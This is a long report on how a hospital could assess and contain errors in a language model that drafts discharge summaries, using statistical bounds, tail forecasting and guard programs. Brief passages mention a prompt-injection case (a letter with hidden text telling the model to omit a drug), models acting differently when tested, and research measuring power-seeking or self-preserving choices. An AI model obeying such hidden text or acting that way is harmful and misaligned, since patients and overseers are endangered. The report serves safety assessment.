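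In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected quantized and watermarked models with a median success rate of 77.4 per cent, while allowing false alarms in 5 per cent of cases where nothing had changed. It could also detect fine-tuning on computer code from the way a model continued Wikipedia articles, after only 42 small training steps. This is further evidence that fine-tuning on one subject affects a model's behaviour on others, although a detectable change isn't necessarily harmful.

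Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 commercial services that offered versions of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's released weights. Some were further from the original than a different model would have been. The hosts may have changed their software in the two years since, but a deployer shouldn't assume that two services offering a model under the same name are equivalent.

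*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. On mathematics and science questions, the models that one service supplied as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from the official ones. A hospital is unlikely to buy from such a service directly, but it may not know where its software supplier buys. Passing the test doesn't prove that a service supplies the model it claims to, because the result applies only to the prompts that the customer tried.

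If the developer keeps the weights secret, the hospital has no trusted copy to compare with. It can instead save a sample of drafts when it first tests the tool, then later rerun the tool on the same extracts and compare the new drafts with the saved ones. This can show that something has changed since the hospital's first tests, but not whether the original model was the one the developer had tested.

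A change in the drafts also may not matter. For example, the model might start writing "discharged home" instead of "went home" but still list every drug correctly. The hospital could compare omission rates directly, but omissions are rare, so this takes far more drafts. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 3 to 6 omissions per 1,000, it would need about 7,800 drafts from each version, compared with about 250 answers from each source in the simulations. Testing for a change in the drafts is therefore useful mainly for deciding when to compare omission rates.

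### Predicting success on new tasks

This evidence suggests that the hospital should be cautious about transferring results, but if no results transferred, it would have to test every model from scratch. Zhou and colleagues have a method for predicting whether a model will answer a new question correctly. They rate how demanding each question is in various respects, and measure how demanding a question has to be before the model starts to fail.

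Eighteen scales rate what a question demands, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and picking out relevant information. Five cover fields of knowledge, such as the applied sciences, which include medicine. The other two rate how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to complete it. A separate measure records how hard the answer is to guess. GPT-4o, a language model, rated 16,108 questions on every scale, following written descriptions of each level. On a sample, its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the ratings five people agreed on.

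The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. For each model and each scale, they fitted a curve on which the chance of success falls as the demand rises:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

Here *d* is the demand, *k* is how steeply the curve falls, and *a* is the model's ability, the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. The measurement of each ability used only questions on which no other demand was higher. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, answered 62 per cent of the questions selected for knowledge of natural science, which gave it an ability of 4.3. If a tester repeated the hardest questions many times, the model's average score would fall below 40 per cent, but its estimated ability would still be 4.3. Ability therefore transfers better than an average score, which depends on the mixture of easy and hard questions.

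In a simplified version with four scales, suppose a model's abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2 and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question's demand on the second scale is 4 and the model's ability is only 2. For their actual predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical program for each model to estimate its chance of success from the question's ratings.

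They measured the predictions by AUROC, the probability that the program gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table compares the program with two others, one that uses a numerical summary of the words in the question and one that is a language model fine-tuned to make predictions. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

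| Basis of the prediction | Questions from familiar tasks | Questions from new tasks | Questions from new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Summary of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The fine-tuned model does as well as the ratings on familiar tasks, but the ratings do better as the questions become less familiar, which is when a deployer most needs help predicting performance. In the 2025 preprint, the AUROCs for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B are 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks but 0.83 and 0.82 on new benchmarks. Microsoft's summary says that the method predicts these models' performance on new tasks with about 88 per cent accuracy, but the AUROCs close to 0.88 are for familiar tasks, and an AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88 per cent of the predictions are right.

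### What the hospital could do with a profile

The hospital could have its extracts rated in the same way. A 20-page record with two conflicting lists of medicines would presumably rate highly for attention, relevant information and length, while a two-page record of a broken wrist would rate low on all three. The hospital could then ask a pharmacist to check the drafts most likely to go wrong. If the risk scores of drafts with and without omissions both follow bell curves of the same width, an AUROC of 0.75 would mean that the riskiest fifth of drafts contains a little over half of the omissions. That would save the pharmacist a worthwhile amount of time, but the unchecked drafts would still contain nearly half of the omissions.

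The hospital couldn't use the profile to estimate its omission rate. The estimated chances of success differed from the actual frequencies by about 1 percentage point on average for familiar tasks and nearly 4 points for new benchmarks. That is very accurate for a model that often fails, but the hospital's pharmacist found omissions in only 0.3 per cent of drafts, so even the smaller error is more than three times the rate the hospital wants to estimate. The error may be smaller for very easy records, but the hospital would have to check this on its own drafts.

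Zhou and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their questions were all text, included few agent tasks, and had too few very hard items to challenge the best models. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. The scales also measure what a model can do, not what it tends to do, so a model with an excellent profile could still tell clinicians what they want to hear. The researchers suggest adding scales for such tendencies.

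A profile also helps with only some of the differences between the developer's tests and the hospital. It can account for harder questions, but it describes the model only in the configuration the researchers tested. Astra's results suggest that the model's apparent ability could fall if a harness discards its reasoning, and fine-tuning or quantization could have the same effect. Someone would have to measure a new profile for each important change. *Scales++ (2025)* uses the same approach to choose smaller sets of test questions, which could reduce the work.

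### What each side has to provide

The developer can help most by reporting, along with the score, enough detail about its test configuration for someone else to reproduce it, including the exact version, prompts, harness, reasoning effort and scoring rule. The hospital has to record the same details about its own configuration, with help from its software supplier, so that each side can see where the two differ.

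They can test the effect of those differences by running the same records through both configurations. Suppose the developer found ten omissions in 2,000 drafts, and the hospital finds 30 when it runs the same test records in its own software. The gap is too large to be due to chance, and differences between patients can't explain it because the records are the same. The hospital can change one setting at a time until it finds the cause. If the hospital finds 11 omissions instead, the test shows no sign of a problem, but with so few failures the hospital's true rate could still be about twice the developer's. If the developer can't share the records, it could run them itself with the hospital's prompts and settings.

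This comparison shows only whether the configurations differ in their effects. The hospital still has to test the model on its own patients' records, which may be longer or more complicated than the developer's. To do this, it needs access to the model before it commits to buying, permission to run tests and report the results, and enough capacity to produce several thousand drafts. It doesn't need the deeper access that OpenAI gave METR, which included the model's raw reasoning. It also can't substitute an outside evaluation for its own tests. METR warns that the public shouldn't rely on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as formal oversight, partly because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information.

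These tests won't stay useful for long unless the developer promises to keep the tested version available, which engineers call pinning the version. The promise needs to cover the serving software as well as the weights, because a host can quantize a model without changing its name. No developer will keep a version running forever, so the hospital also needs a period when both the old and new versions are available. It can then run the same records through both before using the new one for patient summaries.

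## Bounding the failure rate without a list of failures

Once the hospital has a version of the model that won't change, it can try to measure how often serious errors reach patients. As with the pharmacist's count of omissions, it doesn't need to know what causes the errors, as long as it checks summaries chosen at random.

Suppose 50 different triggers cause serious errors, 40 of them undiscovered, and each causes one error in 10 million summaries. Together they cause one serious error in 200,000 summaries. The pharmacist could check hundreds of thousands of summaries without encountering most of the triggers, but an upper bound on the total error rate would cover all 50.

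The sample has to come from the operational profile, the distribution of inputs and circumstances in real use. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that using a system "randomly" doesn't produce such a sample. A pharmacist who checks the first 50 summaries every morning will see few of the ones that clinicians sign in a hurry on Friday evenings, so the calculated limit won't apply to those.

### The rule of three

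If a proportion *p* of signed summaries contain a serious error, the chance that *n* randomly chosen summaries contain none is (1 − p)^n. The hospital wants to know the highest *p* that is still plausible after a clean sample. By convention, it rules out any *p* that would produce a clean sample less than 5 per cent of the time, so it sets

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

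p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after *n* summaries without a serious error, the hospital can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*. To show that it meets its limit of one in 100,000, it must check 300,000 summaries and find no serious error, which is 18 months of work. At five minutes per check, this would take 25,000 hours, or about 15 pharmacists working full time for a year.

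If the pharmacists find any errors, the hospital needs a larger sample to support the same claim.

| Serious errors found | Summaries needed | Time at 200,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 18 months |
| 1 | 474,000 | 28 months |
| 2 | 630,000 | 38 months |
| 3 | 775,000 | 47 months |

The hospital has to choose the row in advance. If it keeps extending the sample until the results look good, its confidence is lower than 95 per cent. It also needs a tool whose true failure rate is well below the limit. If the true rate is half the limit, a sample of 300,000 has only a 22 per cent chance of containing no failures. Even at a tenth of the limit, the tool will fail the test about one time in four.

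The method is practical for less demanding claims. The hospital could check 3,000 summaries, which it produces in under a week, to show that serious errors occur in fewer than one in 1,000.

### The limits of testing

For the most critical systems, the numbers become hopeless. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that a system that has run for *n* hours without failing has only an even chance of surviving another *n*. One way to get this result is to treat all failure rates as equally plausible before the test. The chance of surviving *t* more hours is then

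n / (n + t)

which is a half when t = n. By the same formula, a hospital that had checked 300,000 summaries without finding a serious error would have a 60 per cent chance of getting through the next year's 200,000 without one.

Airliners need critical systems that fail about once in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that testing alone would take about 115,000 years to give a 50 per cent chance of a further billion hours without failure, or over a century with 1,000 copies running at once. By the rule of three, 95 per cent confidence that the system meets the required rate would take three times as long. The requirement isn't excessive. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

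Finding and fixing faults during testing brings diminishing returns. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, while the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054. The faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first, so each later fix removes a smaller share of the risk. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run of the software can give confidence that it hasn't. The hospital faces the same problem if it edits the model's instructions after an error, since the new wording may prevent one omission and cause others.

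Butler and Finelli came to a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, finding that models of how software improves through debugging couldn't remove the need for excessive testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 still highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, while acknowledging that extremely high reliability is very hard to demonstrate this way.

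### Adding confidence from the design

Engineers can use conservative Bayesian inference to combine test results with the confidence they gain from understanding a system's design. Bayesian inference uses the results to revise a prior, the belief held before the tests. In the conservative version, engineers need to specify only part of the prior, and they assume the worst about the rest.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, begin with the probability *P* that a system has no faults that could cause the failures of concern. If it does have such faults, it fails on some unknown proportion *q* of its runs. After *n* runs without failure, the chance that it survives *t* more is

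[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n + t)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n]

The assessor doesn't know *q*, so they use the value that makes this chance smallest. This worst case is an intermediate *q*, where the faults are rare enough to escape the tests but common enough to show up later. The tests would almost certainly have revealed a large *q*, and if *q* were tiny, the faults would hardly ever matter.

Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent confident that a program has no faults, and the program then completes 10,000 runs without failing. The assessor wants to know its chance of surviving the next 100,000. That chance is lowest if any faults would make the program fail about once in 41,000 runs. A program that faulty would pass the tests 78 per cent of the time, so passing lowers the probability of faults only from 5 per cent to just under 4. It would then have about a 9 per cent chance of surviving the next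 100,000 runs. Taking both possibilities into account, the program's chance of surviving them is at least 96 per cent. If the assessor had instead started with no knowledge of the program and treated all failure rates as equally plausible, the chance would be about 9 per cent.

The table gives the guaranteed minimum for other levels of prior confidence.

| Prior confidence that there are no faults | Chance of surviving *n* more runs | Chance of surviving 10*n* more runs |
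|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 96% |
| 90% | 97% | 93% |
| 50% | 83% | 60% |
| 0% | No guaranteed minimum | No guaranteed minimum |

Even 50 per cent confidence helps a good deal, but a single failure invalidates the argument because it proves that the system has a fault, so *P* drops to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage, because engineers usually withdraw a supposedly faultless product when it fails and look for the cause.

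This kind of claim would also suit suppliers. A failure rate depends on how often a customer makes each kind of demand, but a program without faults never fails on any mix of demands within the same range. If a developer could honestly say that its model was 95 per cent likely to be free of serious faults, the hospital could use that figure without comparing its patients with the developer's test records.

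### Models with known faults

No developer can say this about a language model. The hospital's pharmacist has already found six omissions in 2,000 drafts, so the probability that the model has no faults is zero. Even without those omissions, a higher figure would be hard to justify, because nobody can examine a language model's design completely. Assessors can be fairly confident in a simple program whose design they can examine in full. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives the example of an assessor who is 70 per cent confident that a nuclear reactor's protection system has no faults. The hospital might have such confidence in a short conventional program that compares the drugs in a summary with the pharmacy's list.

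The hospital could start from a weaker belief that serious errors are very rare, without claiming that they never happen. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest that an organisation might base such a belief on a series of similar products that have worked for a long time without failing. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses a prior of this kind for neural networks, the family of systems that includes language models. The assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is no worse than some low value ε. To show that the rate is below a limit *L*, they can again assume the worst about everything else. After *n* clean trials, their confidence is at least

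θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − L)^n]

Suppose the hospital is 90 per cent confident, before any checking, that at most one signed summary in a million contains a serious error. It would then need about 83,000 clean summaries, instead of 300,000, to become 95 per cent confident that it meets its limit of one in 100,000. If its prior confidence were only 50 per cent, it would need about 327,000, which is more than it would need without the prior.

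The saving depends entirely on that 90 per cent, which the hospital has no good reason to believe. Drafts omit a medicine about 3,000 times in a million. If every omission were serious, clinicians would have to catch all but one in 3,000, and people who check good drafts all day are unlikely to be that reliable. The developer could report how earlier versions of the model performed, but training a new version can change its behaviour in ways nobody predicts. The hospital also can't avoid the problem by claiming ignorance and treating all failure rates as equally likely. *A Safety Framework* warns that this apparently neutral choice adds its own assumptions, which can make the result dangerously optimistic.

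The formulas also assume that the trials are independent. If the hospital's software fetches the wrong page for everyone discharged one afternoon, 30 errors occur together, and a sample that includes none of those patients misses them all. *Demonstrating Software Reliability* reports that, when tests may be correlated, additional failure-free tests can eventually reduce an assessor's confidence, unless the system could be free of faults. A long run of successes may then mean that the tests are similar rather than that failures are rare.

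Some engineers propose confidence bootstrapping, in which a company begins with a limited deployment and uses each period of safe operation to justify a larger one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes this approach for self-driving cars. Bloomfield and Rushby defend it when the company already has justified confidence in its product. Without that confidence, the company is mostly testing its product on the public, and a hospital that introduced its tool one ward at a time would be testing it on patients.

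### Forecasting failures that haven't happened yet

With ordinary sampling, the pharmacist records only whether each draft was good or bad. A language model usually varies its answers, so repeated drafts from the same record can also show how likely that record is to produce a bad one. If the model writes 100 drafts from the same record and three omit the blood thinner, that record is risky, even if the draft the clinician saw was correct.

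*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for forecasting failures that are too rare to appear in a test. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model's answer shows a particular unwanted behaviour. This probability is tiny for most queries, and much of the risk comes from the few with the highest values. As people send more queries, the highest elicitation probability among them is likely to rise.

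To predict how extreme, they draw on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each test query and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as *p* rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line through the ten points.
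4. Extend the line to find the score that only one query in 10,000, or one in 100,000, would reach, and convert it back to a probability.

If we write each probability as 10^−k, a straight line on this plot means that the worst query's k shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In the invented example below, it shrinks by a third.

| Queries that are at least this risky | Exponent | Elicitation probability | Source |
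|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A tester who tried each of the 1,000 queries once would probably not see the behaviour, but the worst of 100,000 queries would produce it about once in 60 attempts.

Small probabilities also add up. The chance that at least one of many queries produces the behaviour is

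1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If 200,000 queries each had a probability of one in 100,000, this would be 86 per cent, although no single query looks dangerous.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each substance, then used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability that the tested model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than collecting thousands of answers.

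The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. This share rose with more data, reaching 86 per cent for forecasts of 90,000 queries from 900. But the average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent, the remaining 28 per cent must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Even these errors were small in absolute terms, because the probabilities were small, but they would matter to a deployer with millions of users.

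For safety, an underestimate is worse than an overestimate because it gives false reassurance. The method underestimated the true value in 34 per cent of forecasts, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

Another experiment is closer to a deployer's situation. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked whether any would lead the model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving action in a multiple-choice question. The forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 in the cases where a developer would most want a forecast, which are those where no instructions in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not.

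The hospital could adapt the method by having the model write 100 drafts from each of 1,000 records and using a program to count missing drugs. This would help it find the kinds of record for which the model is most likely to omit drugs, but it wouldn't replace the sample of signed summaries. Jones and colleagues assume that the queries in use resemble those in the test, and they give no measure of uncertainty for their forecasts.

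### Using an unsafe copy of the model

Measuring very small elicitation probabilities can take thousands of answers to each query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when they took only its most predictable answer to each, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent when they collected 10,000 varied answers to each.

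To avoid collecting so many answers, they made an unsafe copy of each model by adjusting its internal numbers as it ran, which made harmful answers more common. They then corrected for the adjustment using the probability that each model would give the same answer:

estimated risk = average over all answers of (harmful? 1 or 0) × (probability from the original) / (probability from the copy)

Suppose the copy gives 500 answers, 50 of them harmful, and each harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the copy as from the original. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the original is then 50/500 × 1/1,000, or one in 10,000. This method, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers.

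Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can change the risk enormously. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19 per cent chance when asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread". This was the worst of 25 rewordings, but it shows that the rate measured for one phrasing may be a poor guide to the rate for another.

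They could still predict the worst risk in a large set of questions from a smaller one. But they divided the rewordings at random, so versions of the same question could end up in both sets, which probably made prediction easier. The method also requires the model's weights, so a developer could use it on any of its models, but the hospital could use it only on a model it had downloaded.

### Measuring an agent's reliability

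For agents, how often a task succeeds is only part of what a deployer needs to know. An agent that fails on the same 10 per cent of tasks every time is easier to manage than one that fails on a random 10 per cent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose 12 measures in four groups:

| Group | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result when it repeats a task? | Average of (2 × success rate − 1)² over the tasks |
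| Robustness | Does it cope with rewording, faulty tools and changed formats? | Success rate with reworded instructions, divided by the original rate |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | Average squared gap between confidence and outcome, subtracted from 1 |
| Safety | How often does it break a rule, and how badly? | 1 minus the chance of a violation times its average severity |

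An agent scores 1 for consistency on a task if it succeeds in all five attempts or fails in all five. It scores 0.36 if it succeeds in four of the five and 0.04 if it succeeds in three.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over about two years, on 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Newer models were much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Their confidence estimates had improved and they broke fewer rules, but they were still inconsistent, and many were sensitive to how a task was worded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can approach a task in more ways.

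The researchers left safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 per cent would still score well. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also reports that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic.

These measures help a deployer compare agents and decide how closely to supervise them, but they can't establish that disasters are rare. If an agent broke no serious rule in five attempts at each of the 26 customer-service tasks, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its failure rate at 3/130, or about 2.3 per cent. Repeated attempts at the same task aren't independent, so a more cautious calculation uses only the 26 tasks and gives a limit of about 11 per cent.

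### What the calculations take for granted

All these methods depend on somebody recognising a failure when it happens. Suppose the hospital's pharmacists notice only 80 per cent of serious errors. To support the same claim, they would then have to check 375,000 summaries without finding a serious error. The larger sample compensates if they miss errors at random, but no sample size will help if they never notice some kind of error, such as a drug missing from the extract they check against.

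A program could do the checking more cheaply, but it would have to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly flagged one good summary in 1,000, it would raise 300 false alarms in 300,000 summaries, and someone would have to investigate them all. Even published tests can judge answers wrongly. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of 50 customer-service tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys. The agents' measured accuracy was much higher on these 26 tasks than on all 50.

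The operational profile also has to stay the same. Over 18 months the hospital may open a new clinic, change its record system or lose access to the version of the model it was testing. Its earlier evidence would then be less useful, but not worthless. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example with self-driving cars. After 200 failure-free scenarios in a new setting, an assessor has a guaranteed confidence of 0.844 in the safety claim. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises this to only about 0.899, and adding more hardly helps. The new setting was also easier, with fewer adverse scenarios. A hospital moving to a new version of a model would have less reason to think the change was an improvement.

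None of the calculations apply to an adversary. Random sampling estimates how often an input turns up by chance, but someone who has found a harmful input can use it every day. For example, a patient might bring a letter with hidden text that instructs the model to leave a drug out of the summary. Even if no such letter appeared among the first 300,000 patients, many could appear after someone publishes the trick. Jones and colleagues and Rabanser and colleagues both exclude attackers who adapt to the system. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test would also make the calculation unreliable, although sampling real work avoids most of that problem.

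Forecasting also requires the tester to name the behaviour to look for. Jones and colleagues could forecast instructions for chlorine gas because they had decided to look for them. Nobody would have used their method to forecast emergent misalignment before it was discovered. So the hospital still needs part of the list it was trying to do without, though only the harmful effects, which are easier to list than their triggers.

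The pharmacist's task is broader, because "serious error" can include effects that nobody has listed. A pharmacist who reads a summary with the patient's record may notice something odd that no program was written to detect.

### Who can supply which number

The hospital has to adjust any failure rate the developer measures to its own mix of records. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes a method for safety-related machine learning that estimates a separate failure probability for each situation. Multiplying each probability by how common its situation is, and adding the results, gives the overall rate.

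Suppose a developer tests a model on 90,000 short records and 10,000 long ones and finds no serious errors. If real use has the same mixture, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 serious errors per 100,000 records. But a fifth of the records at the hospital deploying the model are long. In the worst case, all the errors occur in long records, where the error rate could be as high as 3 per 10,000 because only 10,000 were tested. The hospital's overall rate could then be 6 per 100,000, twice the developer's limit.

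| Number | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Failures and trials for each kind of input | Can supply for its own test configuration | Must check with its own prompts and software |
| How common each kind of input is | Cannot know | Must supply |
| Tail estimates for named behaviours | Can supply, since it has the weights | Can supply if it has the weights, or less efficiently through repeated sampling |
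| Consistency and sensitivity to rewording | Can supply for general tasks | Must measure for its own task |
| Performance of earlier versions | Can supply | Knows only its own experience |
| How serious each failure is | Can only guess | Must decide |
| How many bad drafts its staff catch | Cannot know | Must measure |
| Serious errors in signed summaries | Cannot know | Must measure |

The hospital's limit applies to the figure in the last row. Calculating that figure from the other rows may take as many drafts as measuring it directly, which requires checking 300,000 summaries. If drafts omit a medicine three times in 1,000 and every omission is serious, clinicians must catch at least 299 of every 300 omissions. By the rule of three, the hospital could show this if clinicians caught 900 omissions in a row, but it would take 300,000 drafts to produce that many.

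The hospital could save time by removing drugs from some draft summaries, seeing whether clinicians notice, and correcting every summary before it leaves the hospital. Testing 900 altered drafts might take only a few weeks. But the test would cover only errors that somebody had thought of, so the result wouldn't show how well clinicians catch others.

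## Limiting the harm from failures nobody foresaw

A hospital that can't show that its model rarely makes serious errors can still try to keep those errors from reaching patients. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the dependability perspective, in which engineers trust the AI as little as they can and base their assurance on simpler parts around it. The alternative, the trustworthiness perspective, is to make the model good enough to rely on through careful training, testing and built-in safeguards. Most systems fall between the two, depending on how much the assurance case relies on the model.

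### The case for each approach

The trustworthiness approach reduces errors in the model itself. A developer that halves its model's error rate halves the number of errors that every customer's checks have to catch, without adding false alarms. Checking may also add little when the model is better at the job than the people who check it. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, reviewers who didn't know who had written each one-line summary rated the model's above the physicians' for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that training a model to follow written principles seems rather effective.

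In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) doubt that such training can provide assurance, because many of the remaining faults may be extremely rare. They borrow an example from the safety engineer Philip Koopman, in which two systems each fail about once in a million uses. The first has 100 serious faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 million uses. The second has 100,000, each of which causes a failure once in 100 billion uses. After a billion uses, engineers will have seen all the faults in the first system but only about 1 per cent of those in the second, so if they fix every fault they have seen, the second system will be almost as dangerous as before. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that language models are like the second system, with huge numbers of individually rare defects.

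The best argument for the dependability approach is that the hospital can fully understand a short program that compares two lists of medicines. If the program works, no summary that lacks a listed drug will leave the hospital, whatever model wrote the draft. This remains true after the developer releases a new version or somebody fine-tunes the model on insecure code. Engineers have long used software of unknown pedigree this way, and *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar practice with generative AI. Based on interviews with 18 senior practitioners, it identifies containment as one of four ways organisations establish trust.

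The hospital would benefit from both approaches, since a better model makes fewer errors for the hospital's checks to catch. But a developer can't deliberately train out a failure that nobody has thought of, so the hospital has to rely more on containment for such failures.

### What a guard needs

A guard checks the model's output against a rule and blocks any output that breaks the rule. For the blood thinner, the rule might be that the summary must include every drug on the pharmacy's list as a current medicine. The guard will block a draft that omits the drug, whatever caused the omission, so the hospital can build the guard without a list of the model's failure modes.

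A guard needs a definition of an unacceptable output. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that engineers can't make a system tolerate faults without well-defined requirements, because they would have no way to recognise an error. If a summary lists every drug but doubles the dose of one, a guard that compares only the names will pass it. A guard can stop a failure with an unforeseen cause, but it may miss an unforeseen kind of bad output.

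The hospital can partly fix this by defining what is acceptable and blocking everything else. For example, it could restrict the medicines section to names, doses and frequencies that match the pharmacy's list. This would block many bad outputs that nobody had imagined, along with some good ones, such as a note that a patient can't swallow large tablets.

The guard also needs reliable information. Bloomfield and Rushby describe safety software that checks a self-driving car's planned movements against the same picture of the road that the main system uses. If a pedestrian is missing from that picture, the check can't protect them.

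### Containing a failure

Some outputs are much easier to check than to produce. Writing a rota for a hospital ward is hard, but a conventional program can confirm that it covers every shift and gives no nurse two shifts at once. If the rota breaks a rule, the program can send the model an error report and ask for a new rota. Bloomfield and Rushby describe this approach for plans, schedules and computer code. They warn that a checker may be unable to assess a sufficiently original design, just as an aerodynamic simulator might be unable to assess a lopsided aeroplane. For some tasks without a simple check, the deployer can look for faults by running the model several times with one detail changed. A loan decision, for example, should not change with the applicant's race.

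Conventional software can also enforce limits on actions. A drone controlled by AI can fly freely inside a permitted area while ordinary navigation software tracks its position and an ordinary guidance system takes over if the drone crosses the boundary. If the hospital lets an agent order repeat prescriptions, a program can refuse any dose above the maximum its pharmacists have set. Restricting permissions goes further, because it removes the ability to act. An agent whose account can't send messages outside the hospital can't email a patient's record to a stranger, and nobody has to write a rule for recognising such an email.

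A deployer can also restrict the model to certain circumstances, which engineers call its operational design domain. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) explains that the deployer has to define the domain, detect when the system has left it and switch to something safe. If the hospital permits drafts only for adults on general wards, its software has to recognise a child's record and send it to a clinician to summarise by hand. Sometimes it's easier to change the job. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that an autonomous shuttle bus with its own track wouldn't need the sophisticated perception required on a public road.

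Fallback and recovery limit the damage after a failure. If a guard blocks a draft, a clinician can write the summary, as long as the hospital still has enough staff. If the hospital discovers a bad summary a week later, it needs to know which family doctor received it to correct the error. For an agent, it makes sense to allow reversible actions, such as making a booking that the hospital can cancel, more freely than irreversible ones, such as sending a message that could wrongly tell a patient they have cancer.

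Nuclear power stations use several of these methods in layers. One system runs the plant, a second intervenes to keep it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down if the others fail. The safety claim depends on the third, but the second is still useful because it reduces the number of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive. Similarly, the hospital could have another language model review each draft and send it back for any corrections before the simple program compares the lists. The reviewing model wouldn't need strong assurance if the program could catch every error that mattered. For errors the program can't detect, such as a misleading account of the patient's illness, the hospital would rely on the reviewing model and the clinician.

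### Shared weaknesses

Suppose one draft in 1,000 contains a serious error, and the guard misses 1 per cent of these errors independently of what caused them. The proportion of summaries that go out with a serious error is

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

which is exactly the hospital's limit. Out of 200,000 drafts a year, 200 contain a serious error and two of these get past the guard.

Now suppose that the guard is blind to 10 per cent of the errors because it shares the model's weakness, and still misses 1 per cent of the rest. The proportion becomes

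1/1,000 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.000109

or about 1.1 in 10,000. That is 22 serious errors a year, eleven times the limit. Improving the guard's performance on the other errors would hardly help. Even if it caught all of them, the shared weakness would let through 20 a year. To meet the limit, the hospital has to keep the shared weakness to at most 1 per cent of the errors, however good the guard is otherwise.

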